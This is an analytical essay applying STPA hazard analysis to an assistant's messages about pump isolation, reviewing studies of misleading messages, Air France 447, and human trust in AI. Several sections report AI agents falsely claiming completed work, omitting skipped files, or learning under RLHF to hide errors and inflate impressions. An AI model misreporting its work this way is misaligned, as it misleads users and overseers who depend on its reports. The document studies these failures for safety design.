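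The alternative repair keeps the belief as an outcome but records it beside the hazard reference at the end of the entry. Leveson and Thomas let the analyst add the result, or a comment on the reasoning, when the link to the hazard isn't obvious. With messages it often isn't, because a message leads to a hazard through what its recipient does. The analyst should write out the steps: the assistant reports that the pump is isolated, the fitter believes it, and she opens a live pump.

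The analyst can also list "a fitter believes that a live pump is isolated" as a sub-hazard. It meets the definition of a hazard because it is a state of the system that leads to an injury in bad enough conditions. The sub-hazard applies whether the belief comes from the assistant's messages or from a misleading notice on the pump-house door. It specifies that the pump is live because the same belief does no harm when it is correct.

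The fitter's belief then appears twice, as a sub-hazard for the assistant and as a cause of her own unsafe action. This duplication seems fairly harmless, since it leads to one constraint on the assistant and another on the fitter's work. A more serious drawback is that nobody can inspect a belief as they would a casing. The two repairs are compatible, since an analyst can name the action by its function and use the belief to explain the link to the hazard.

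### Why the reader's earlier beliefs can stand in the context

The effect of a message depends on what its reader already believes, so some entries have to mention those beliefs. The rule against beliefs allows this because it applies to the beliefs of the controller whose action the analyst is examining, which here is the assistant. Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include states of the controlled process. The reader of a message is part of that process, so the context can include her existing beliefs, just as it can include an aircraft's speed when the aircraft is being controlled.

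An analyst can therefore write "while the fitter believes that the assistant reads a sensor", but not "while the assistant believes that the fitter will check". When the analyst examines the fitter's own unsafe action, opening a live pump, the fitter is the controller, so her beliefs go back into the scenario step.

In STPA, the same party is commonly both a controller and a controlled process. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI system can be a controller or part of a controlled process. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats both a software engineer and the coding agent she directs as controllers that are also controlled processes. The fitter has both roles too, because she controls the pump and the assistant's messages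 act on her.

### Enumerating the contexts

An analyst who chooses contexts by intuition will miss some. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) gives a procedure for listing them all. It represents an unsafe control action as (S, T, CA, C), where S is the source, T is the type (either "provided" or "not provided"), CA is the control action and C is the context. A context assigns values to a set of variables. Software can generate every combination of values, and engineers then strike out the ones that aren't hazardous.

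Thomas's example is a computer that opens the doors of a train. The train is moving or stopped, there is an emergency or not, and the train is at a platform or not, which gives eight contexts. Opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous whatever the other two values are, so those four contexts become one row. Merging contexts in this way reduces the eight to four rows. For each context, he also asks whether the command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late. In an emergency on a stopped train, opening the doors is right, but opening them late is hazardous.

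The same procedure works for the pump. P-101 has two actual states, isolated and live, and the fitter can be in any of 18 states, so there are 36 contexts. There are 48 classes of message, each of which sets some variables and leaves the others alone. With the two types, that gives 36 × 48 × 2 = 3,456 candidate entries before any questions about timing. A computer can list them instantly, but reading them all would take an engineer a long time.

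Most of them merge or drop out. For "tells the fitter that P-101 is isolated", all 18 contexts drop out if the pump really is isolated at that moment, at least until timing comes in. If the pump is live, the made-up rule for the fitter's behavior has her open the casing unchecked in 12 contexts and try the breaker in the other 6. Those 6 still count, because trying the breaker is a safeguard, and Leveson and Thomas want the analyst to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it. All 18 contexts therefore merge into one row, "while P-101 is live".

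Worst-case reasoning can make every message count as unsafe, because in a bad enough case the fitter might open a live pump even after reading a message about the canteen. To avoid this, the analyst can require that the message itself makes the reader more likely to take the dangerous action or, for a missing message, that receiving it would have made her less likely to. Thomas's procedure does not include this requirement, and applying it takes judgement.

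Thomas describes the generated list as a superset of the real hazardous actions, so the engineers only have to remove entries. That holds only if the list of variables is right. He takes the variables from the hazards. For example, the hazard "doors open while the train is moving" gives the train's motion as a variable. "A casing opened while the pump is live" gives the pump's state but no beliefs, so a strict application would leave out the fitter's state of mind. The sub-hazard about a fitter who believes that a live pump is isolated adds her belief about the pump. Her priority and her belief about the assistant's source would need their own sub-hazards.

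The procedure also checks for contexts where acting and not acting are both hazardous. During a fire on a moving train, opening the doors could let passengers fall out, and keeping them closed could trap them. Thomas suggests changing the design so that passengers can escape into the next car. An assistant in this kind of conflict has more options than a door controller, because it can usually send a different message instead of choosing between one message and silence.

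### The pump assistant's table

The table below applies the four types to the assistant. Every entry can lead to somebody opening the casing while the pump is live. "TBD" marks a value that the engineers have not yet set, as in the brake example.

| Type | Unsafe control action by the assistant | Constraint on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Tells the fitter that P-101 is isolated while it is live | Must not tell her that P-101 is isolated while it is live |
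| Given | Tells her, truly, that the motor is locked off while the pump is undrained and she believes that locking off is always the last step | Must not report the lock-off without adding that the pump is undrained |
| Given | Tells her that it has read a breaker sensor while its only source is the log and P-101 is live | Must not claim a sensor reading while its only source is the log |
| Given | Tells her that the restart is urgent while P-101 is live and she has not tried the breaker | Must not mention the deadline before she has tried the breaker |
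| Not given | Does not tell her that P-101 is live while it is live and she believes that it is isolated | Must tell her that P-101 is live if she believes that it is isolated |
| Too early | Tells her, truly, that P-101 is isolated more than TBD minutes before she opens the casing, while others can still restore the power | Must report the isolation within TBD minutes of the start of work |
| Too late | Tells her that the power is back on after she has begun to unbolt the casing | Must tell her that the power is back on before she begins to unbolt the casing |
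| Out of order | Sends an old report of isolation after a newer report that the power is back on, while P-101 is live | Must send reports in the order of the events |
| Repeated wrongly | Repeats a report from the same log entry while P-101 is live and she is waiting for a second confirmation | Must not repeat a report without adding that the source is the same |
| Withdrawn too soon | Withdraws a warning that P-101 is live while it is still live | Must keep the warning up until the pump is isolated |
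| Left up too long | Leaves "P-101 is isolated" on her tablet after the power is back on | Must withdraw the report when the power comes back on |

The report about the motor is the most awkward case because it is true, so a check for false statements would pass it. If the electrician has done his part early, a fitter who thinks the electrician always goes last will conclude from the report that the valves are shut and the pump is drained. The entry has to mention her belief about the order of the jobs, because the same report is harmless and probably useful to a fitter who knows they can happen in any order.

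*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis and finds a related hazard, in which a report goes out by email while validation errors are unresolved. Because the condition concerns the validation checks, sending the email would be unsafe even if every statement in the report later turned out to be correct.

The last three entries fit the fourth type, duration, only loosely because sending a message is a single event. But a report stays on the tablet after it is sent, which makes it similar to continuous braking. Leveson and Thomas show that an analyst can treat braking either as one continuous action or as separate commands to start and stop, and will find the same problems either way. A strict analyst could mark the fourth type as not applicable and give "withdraws the report" its own row.

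"Too early" can also overlap with other entries. If the assistant reports that the pump is isolated before the electrician has finished, the entry about a live pump already covers that false report. Thomas notes the same overlap for the train, where opening the doors before it has stopped is the same as opening them while it is moving. The "too early" entry in the pump table is for a report that was true when the fitter read it at eight but no longer true when she started work at noon.

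Some of the constraints depend on things the assistant can't observe. It doesn't know what the fitter believes, so it can't warn only the people who are mistaken. It could instead warn everybody assigned to the pump, but people who receive many unnecessary warnings may stop reading them. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) allows for this kind of problem. In its table for a self-driving system, the unsafe forms of the control action "Inform human driver" include giving too much information as well as giving none.

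The assistant has no direct information about the pump's state either. Thomas points out that nobody can design a controller to act safely if it lacks the values that the hazards depend on. So an assistant that reads only the log may break the constraint against reporting a live pump as isolated, however well its developers train it. The plant could connect the assistant to sensors on the breaker and valves, or restrict it to reporting what the log shows.

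Such a restriction is easier to enforce if the assistant doesn't write freely. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricted, domain-specific languages for what AI agents read and write, partly so that something outside the agent can check it. For example, the plant's software could reject any report of isolation that lacked a sensor reading. Such checks matter because agents also misreport their own work. The paper describes an agent that is assigned a five-step cyberattack, succeeds after only the first and last steps, and reports that it completed all five. But an assistant limited to a restricted language can no longer say whatever would be most useful, which was much of the reason for using a language model.

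### How published analyses treat messages

Analysts already use the five-part form of an unsafe control action for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), for instance, describes it as part of a hazard analysis process for AI systems. Analysts differ in where they put the content of messages, and they often leave it out of the table of unsafe control actions.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of their seven control actions is "Chat commands", which covers the instructions that an engineer types to the agent. The entries concern whether she sends commands when the agent is failing at its task or working normally, and whether she sends them too early or too late. None of them depends on what the command says, so "run the tests again" and "delete the tests" would fall in the same cell. They chose a high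 level of abstraction to keep the analysis manageable. The agent's only control actions are writing code and running shell commands, so there is no row for its messages to the engineer.

The messages reappear in the scenario step, as expected if the analyst treats them as feedback. A language model generated about 250 scenarios from the 22 unsafe control actions, and a separate instance of the model sorted them into general types, including outdated feedback, false or fabricated feedback, and feedback that a controller can interpret in more than one way.

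Carlucci and colleagues identified one effect of the agent's messages with a second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently. An analyst could have written this into the STPA table as "The agent tells the reviewer that a change is harmless while the change disables a safeguard." The table already has a similar entry for code, "Writes code containing security vulnerabilities," which groups an unlimited number of programs by what is wrong with them.

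Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat bad messages as hazards. They analysed an assistant in ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they found 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50, including one about recommending trails during hazardous conditions. The unsafe control actions they then examine concern data scientists who change the model or its prompts. Because they treat the assistant's recommendations only as hazards, they don't examine when a particular recommendation would be dangerous, or whether a late or missing one would be. Their general example of a hazard, a system that "produces faulty information", also wouldn't cover the true report about the motor.

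The closest match to the pump table comes from a study of truck traffic at a Dutch port, which did not involve a language model. When a container terminal closes unexpectedly, trucks waiting outside can block the road to other terminals. The port's managers put up signs that send drivers to a holding area, but many drivers ignore them. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, applied STPA to the problem using port documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of the port's management. They identified ten constraints, 92 unsafe control actions and over 400 scenarios, and designed a set of 29 measures meant to help avoid all the scenarios.

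One of the unsafe control actions is "Driver tells other drivers via social media to drive to closed terminal". It describes the message by its function, whatever the driver typed, and the terminal's closure is an actual condition. The drivers' beliefs appear in the scenarios. The scenarios for driving to a closed terminal include drivers who had the wrong closing time, received conflicting messages, or heard from colleagues that they could still get in by ignoring the signs. Some of this information may well have been correct. A driver's goals, such as meeting a delivery deadline, also affect how he acts on it.

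However, Phillips and colleagues had not yet interviewed any drivers. They worked out what drivers might believe from their own knowledge of the system, using a list of questions from France's extension of STPA, and planned interviews for later. An analyst who fills in the pump table at a desk is likewise working out what the fitter might believe without having interviewed the fitter.

Once the table is complete, each unsafe control action leads to several scenarios. The port study produced a little over four per action, while Carlucci and colleagues had about eleven. At those rates, the eleven entries for P-101 would lead to roughly 50 to 125 scenarios. A small team could get through that many, although Carlucci and colleagues found their 250 too detailed to use until they grouped them.

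## Messages that cause a wrong estimate of the system's state

A fitter who thinks a live pump is isolated is in danger, however she came to think so. A message can leave her with that belief in at least five ways.

| Route | Message | Her belief before | Her belief after | What becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "P-101 is isolated", while it is live | Doesn't know | It is isolated | Opening the casing |
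| True statement, false implication | "The electrician went out to P-101 at eight", when he was called away before starting | Doesn't know | It is isolated | Opening the casing |
| Out of date | "P-101 is isolated", true at eight but not after noon | It is isolated (correct) | It is isolated (now wrong) | Opening the casing after noon |
| Omission | A job summary that leaves out a blocked drain line | It has drained, as usual | It has drained, as usual | Opening a casing under pressure |
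| Wrong certainty | "P-101 is isolated", true, but known only from an order | It is probably isolated | It is certainly isolated | Skipping the check at the breaker |

When a report goes out of date or leaves something out, the fitter's belief stays the same. An analyst who looked only for messages that change beliefs would miss both cases, so they also have to compare the fitter's belief with the pump's actual state.

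### False statements

AI agents often report work as done when they haven't done it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of a customer service benchmark in which a database shows what the agent did. An agent might tell a customer that her refund has gone to her card when the database contains no refund. Agents ended with such a false claim in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs.

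A customer who sees the claim, though, doesn't know whether the task failed, and if she believes a false claim, she stops chasing her refund. The share of claims that are false is therefore more useful to her. If the agents also claimed completion every time they succeeded, that share was about one in nine in those two domains.

In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. Advani thinks independent checking may be a promising defence, but wants more environments like this before drawing a causal conclusion.

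The recipient can also be a program. Advani asked five language models to judge whether the agents had finished their tasks, and the agents' confident closing language misled the models. Even with the full task specification, their best score was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding an AI supervisor to the control structure may therefore add another controller with the same wrong belief.

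False reports are also common in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one conversation, an agent said it had changed code to ensure that certain database tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

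That user found out because he tested the result. A single false item in a long report is harder to catch. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about delegating work to agents, quotes someone who learned later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Agents misreported their own actions in 679 of the complaints (10.3%) and the state of their environment in another 213 (3.2%). These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport.

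An analyst can classify these messages without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anybody. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical environments that report success after making no progress. The agents may have misjudged the situation, or they may report success as a default way of ending the task. In either case, the recipient wrongly believes that the task succeeded.

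The best evidence on how readily people believe false statements comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

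| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't include ratings made without a suggestion, so it doesn't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made alone. The AI was simulated, and the experimenters chose its error rate. But other trials found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians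 less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### True statements with false implications

When a television interviewer asked President Clinton in 1998 about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, he answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." This was true, because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce paltering, which it defines as actively using truthful statements to create a misleading impression.

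Paltering differs from lying because each statement is true, and from omission because the speaker does say something. It works because people expect an answer to be relevant to their question. If the fitter asks whether P-101 is isolated and hears that the electrician went out to it at eight, she assumes that this answers her question.

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, with more than 1,750 participants according to Time. Negotiators who paltered, or misled with true statements, did about as well as those who lied outright and better than those who told the truth, but they also risked ending up with no deal. This suggests a misleading truth can influence people about as much as a lie, though a negotiation's outcome is only indirect evidence of what the other side believed.

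People who paltered thought it more ethical than lying because their statements were true, but their targets mostly disagreed once they found out. Fradera describes an experiment in which a buyer concealed commercial plans and a large budget by either paltering or lying. Participants judged both equally bad and didn't want to do business with either kind of buyer again. Targets judged paltering more harshly when it was a reply to a direct question, as it usually would be in the fitter's case.

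One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors say she was not involved in collecting data for any of the six main experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. The three say she was involved in the second pilot study, so that study deserves more caution than the rest.

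An AI can cause a wrong estimate of the system's state without intending to mislead. For example, a coding agent might report that all the tests pass when none of them covers the code it changed. Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They found that 69.3% overstated the success of the task, sometimes alongside real edits and passing checks. Their sample excludes misleading claims that nobody noticed.

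### Old reports and wrong certainty

A report that is true when the fitter reads it becomes less reliable over time, and an analyst can estimate how fast. Suppose somebody restores power to an isolated pump at random, once every 50 hours on average. The chance that this has happened within t hours of the report is 1 − e^(−t/50), which is about 8% after four hours. If the plant accepts at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, the fitter can rely on the report for only three minutes. Most jobs take longer, so the plant would need a lock that only the fitter can remove, or a fresh check just before the fitter starts.

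Certainty is harder to analyse because the statement may be correct. If the log correctly lists the pump as isolated, the fitter who skips the breaker check is not harmed on that job. But if the log is wrong for one job in a hundred and she skips the check on a thousand jobs, she will open about ten live pumps. The unsafe action is therefore the habit of skipping the check, which the assistant's true reports encourage as much as its false ones.

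An analyst can capture this by writing the entry's context in terms of the evidence: "The assistant reports without qualification that P-101 is isolated while its only evidence is an order." This is an actual condition that somebody can check, whether or not the pump is live. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records support but may still be true.

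The list of belief states also needs a fourth value, "probably isolated", because the three used so far (isolated, live and unknown) can't distinguish a fitter who is fairly sure from one who is certain. Adding it raises the number of recipient states from 18 to 24.

An AI's message can raise certainty by citing sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model. Across 736 responses, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. When they thought that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, against 34% without such a source. But they resisted wrong advice less often (35%, against 92%).

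The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and the study did not assign supporting sources at random. Wrong answers that came with a convincing source may have been more plausible even without it, so the citation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The advice helped on average, but a hazard analyst still has to deal with cases where it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

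### Air France 447 and the silent stall warning

The absence of a message can also mislead. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

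The pilots believed the false speed only briefly. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said, "we've lost the speeds". They now correctly believed that the speed was unknown. But they received no message that the computers had found the speed measurements inconsistent, and they never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

Some of what the displays showed was accurate but easy to misread. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot which way to steer, had been showing the pilots how to hold their altitude. It disappeared and came back in a different mode, now showing them how to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The pilot flying may have followed it, believing it was still keeping him level.

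He kept raising the nose, and the aircraft stalled. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall", had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected. About 45 seconds later it started again and continued for 54 seconds. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

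The stall warning stopped because the computers were designed to reject angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning needed a valid reading. The measured speeds fell that low during the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

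The stall warning therefore sounded when the pilot took the correct action and stopped when he pulled back, which kept the aircraft in the stall. A pilot who took silence to mean "not stalled" could have gone from suspecting a stall to believing that pulling back had cured it. Continuing to pull back would then seem reasonable.

Nobody knows whether the pilot thought this. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning, and the BEA says only that the stops and starts must have confused the captain, who had returned to the cockpit as the warning stopped. By then it was probably too late to recover. The silence also can't explain why the crew didn't respond to the warning as a stall during the first 54 seconds, when it sounded continuously. The BEA suggests that the two brief warnings may have made it seem unreliable, and that another alarm may have made it hard to hear.

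Still, the design was clearly at fault, because silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers could not determine whether it was. An analyst could write the unsafe control action as "The system stops the stall warning while the aircraft is stalled." A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would have distinguished the two meanings. Flying reported that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. The plant assistant needs a similar distinction, because a fitter who sees no alert on her tablet can't tell whether the pump is safe or the tablet has lost its connection.

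Air traffic controllers in Dakar also had a wrong estimate of the aircraft's position. Their traffic display was still on trial and had no satellite connection to the aircraft. According to the BEA, it encouraged a picture of the flight that was unrelated to its real position. The first emergency alert went out about six hours after the crash.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives one explanation of why an AI would learn to send misleading reports. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare examples of a model's behavior and training favors whatever they prefer. Earlier theory had assumed that these evaluators saw everything the model did, but the paper considers evaluators who see only part of it.

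In their model, s is the full sequence of events and G(s) is its true value to the evaluator. G_obs(s) is the value she expects after seeing only part of s and forming a belief about the rest. The overestimation error is

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

It is zero unless things look better to her than they are. The underestimation error, E⁻, has the subtraction the other way round.

The main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. An evaluator who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. If the installation failed and the agent hid the error, she values it at 0.8, an overestimation error of 0.8. If the agent had shown her the error, she would have valued it at 0. Training therefore rewards the agent for hiding errors, even if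 nobody intended that.

Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training settles on a policy worse than the best one, the policy increases the average overestimation error, which they call deceptive inflation, sacrifices true value to make a better impression, which they call overjustification, or does both. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends in a fixed way on what happened. The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call that case unrealistic.

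The formula has a limitation for hazard analysts because it measures errors about value, and an evaluator can get the total value right while being wrong about the facts. If she thinks pump P-101 is isolated and P-102 is live when the reverse is true, she may value the situation correctly and still send the fitter to the wrong pump.

The model also left out messages by assuming, for simplicity, that AI systems do not tell people the outcomes of the systems' own actions. Lang and colleagues mentioned, as a more speculative possibility, that systems might one day do so. Agents now routinely report these outcomes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, with defects planted in every set, and compared each final report with a record of which files the agent had opened. They counted a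 file as covered if the agent had read even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

| Coverage and what the report said about it | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
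| Missed files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

The second row covers false statements and the third covers omissions. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs came from a task whose defects were hard to find. But their readers knew the review was incomplete and had a reason to look further, while readers of the other incomplete reports might ship the software without looking further.

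These rates probably overstate how often agents do this in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may score an honest report of partial work lower than a claim of completion, which is close to the pressure that Lang and colleagues described. The agents may also have always finished their work during training, and so never learned to distinguish finishing from saying that they had finished. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. OpenAI's reported remedy was to include impossible tasks in training and reward honest admissions of failure. Three later OpenAI models in the study were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.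 The study didn't compare these models with versions trained without the remedy, so the remedy may have helped but left most of the problem.

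## Messages that cause a wrong model of the AI

A fitter who wrongly believes that the assistant reads live sensors is in danger on every job where she relies on it, whereas a wrong belief that P-101 is isolated endangers her only until she finishes that job or somebody corrects her.

Suppose on Monday the assistant tells a new fitter, "The breaker sensor shows that P-101 is isolated." It has no such sensor, but P-101 is isolated and she finishes the job safely. On Thursday she asks about another pump, and the assistant replies, "P-118 is isolated." She assumes a sensor shows this too, so she opens the casing without trying the breaker. The pump is still live because the electrician hasn't reached it yet. An analyst who looked only at Thursday's exchange would find the false report, but not the reason she acted on it without checking.

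Experience does little to correct her mistake. Suppose that a report taken from the log is wrong one time in a hundred, and that a report from a sensor would be wrong one time in ten thousand. The chance that fifty log reports in a row are all correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%. For sensor reports it is 99.5%. Fifty correct reports in a row are therefore likely in either case, and they make her belief that the assistant reads the sensors slightly more plausible. When a report turns out to be false, she may conclude that a sensor has failed, which corrects her belief about that pump but leaves her wrong about the assistant.

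### What a reader can misjudge

Errors about the AI fall into five kinds, depending on what the reader gets wrong.

| What she misjudges | A message that could cause it | What becomes unsafe later |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI knows, and from where | "The breaker sensor shows that P-101 is isolated", taken from the log | Opening any pump on the assistant's word |
| How reliable it is | A long, correct answer about bearing grease | Trusting it equally about isolation |
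| What it has already done | "I've sent the electrician to P-102", when it has not | Starting on P-102 at the usual time |
| What it is permitted to do | "I'll keep P-101 off while you work", when it has no control over the breaker | Working without fitting her own lock |
| Whether it is an AI | "Checked it myself, all good", signed with a person's name | Counting the message as an eyewitness report |

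Underestimating the AI can be dangerous too. If the plant connects the assistant to real sensors and nobody tells the fitter, she may ignore a correct warning that the pump is live, thinking it is another out-of-date log entry.

Errors about what the AI has done overlap with wrong estimates of the system's state, because a false report of finished work misleads the reader about both the work and the AI. An analyst can record both effects. Errors about permission concern the control structure. The fitter who relies on the assistant to keep the pump off believes in a control action that doesn't exist. She could also make the opposite mistake and assume the assistant can only read records when its account can restart pumps.

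So far the recipient state includes only the first kind, the assistant's source. Adding a three-valued variable for each of the other four kinds would multiply the 24 states by 81, giving 1,944, so the analyst again has to choose which ones to include.

Telling the fitter that the assistant is a language model would not prevent most of these errors. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between structural mental models, which cover how a system works, and functional ones, which cover how a person could use it. A fitter might have a fair idea of how language models work without knowing that this one reads a log. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* likewise argues that people need to analyse an AI's behavior as well as understand its technology. In its study, players who won more often had better estimates of the AI agent's abilities.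 However, they took the survey after the game, so they may have learned about the agent by winning rather than won because they understood it.

### The gap between accuracy and confidence

People find it hard to judge from an AI's explanation whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 301 people read questions with a language model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The study compared people's estimates with each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

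One way to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to pick a correct answer and an incorrect answer at random and check which has the higher confidence. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

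People also overestimated how often the models were right, which the choice of questions may partly explain. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high. But the selection can't explain why people were so much worse than the models at separating right answers from wrong ones, because both faced the same questions.

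A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure", as they should be. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

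The plant assistant could have the same effect by adding a paragraph about the standard isolation procedure to "P-101 is isolated". The paragraph might be accurate but contain no evidence that anybody had followed the procedure on P-101. If it only makes the fitter more confident that P-101 is isolated, it causes a wrong estimate of the system's state. It causes a wrong model of the AI if she also comes to think that the assistant is generally well informed. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in single answers, so their results don't show that a long explanation makes people trust the next answer more.

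Steyvers and colleagues found that both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" used for the answers it was least confident in. They simulated this by keeping only the responses from the second experiment whose wording happened to match. People with better-informed doubts still did not choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. A fitter who doubts the assistant can test the breaker herself.

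### How people learn when an AI errs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how people learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they had the answer computed for them instead. Accepting therefore paid, on average, only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn which ones Marvin got wrong.

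Marvin's advice to one worker was wrong for every small circle and right for everything else. She lost money by following it on a small red circle and learned to reject his advice on those. She then accepted his wrong advice on small blue circles several times before learning to reject that too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she worked out that the color didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so, although the rule had only two parts and she saw the result of every decision.

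Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed a more complicated rule. Learning was hardest when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest. In that version, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results may overstate how well people learn when an AI is wrong.

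Errors in the isolation log are probably of this harder kind. A fitter could learn to be careful soon after an order, before the electrician gets to the pump, but the log's other errors can happen at any time. The fitter also gets worse feedback than the workers did. She can discover an error safely by trying the breaker, but if she trusts the assistant and skips that check, she discovers it by opening a live pump.

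An accurate model of an AI can also become wrong when developers update the AI. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues argue that an update can make the AI more accurate but the team less accurate, because the AI no longer behaves as the user has learned to expect. In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action may then be the failure to send the fitter a message explaining what had changed.

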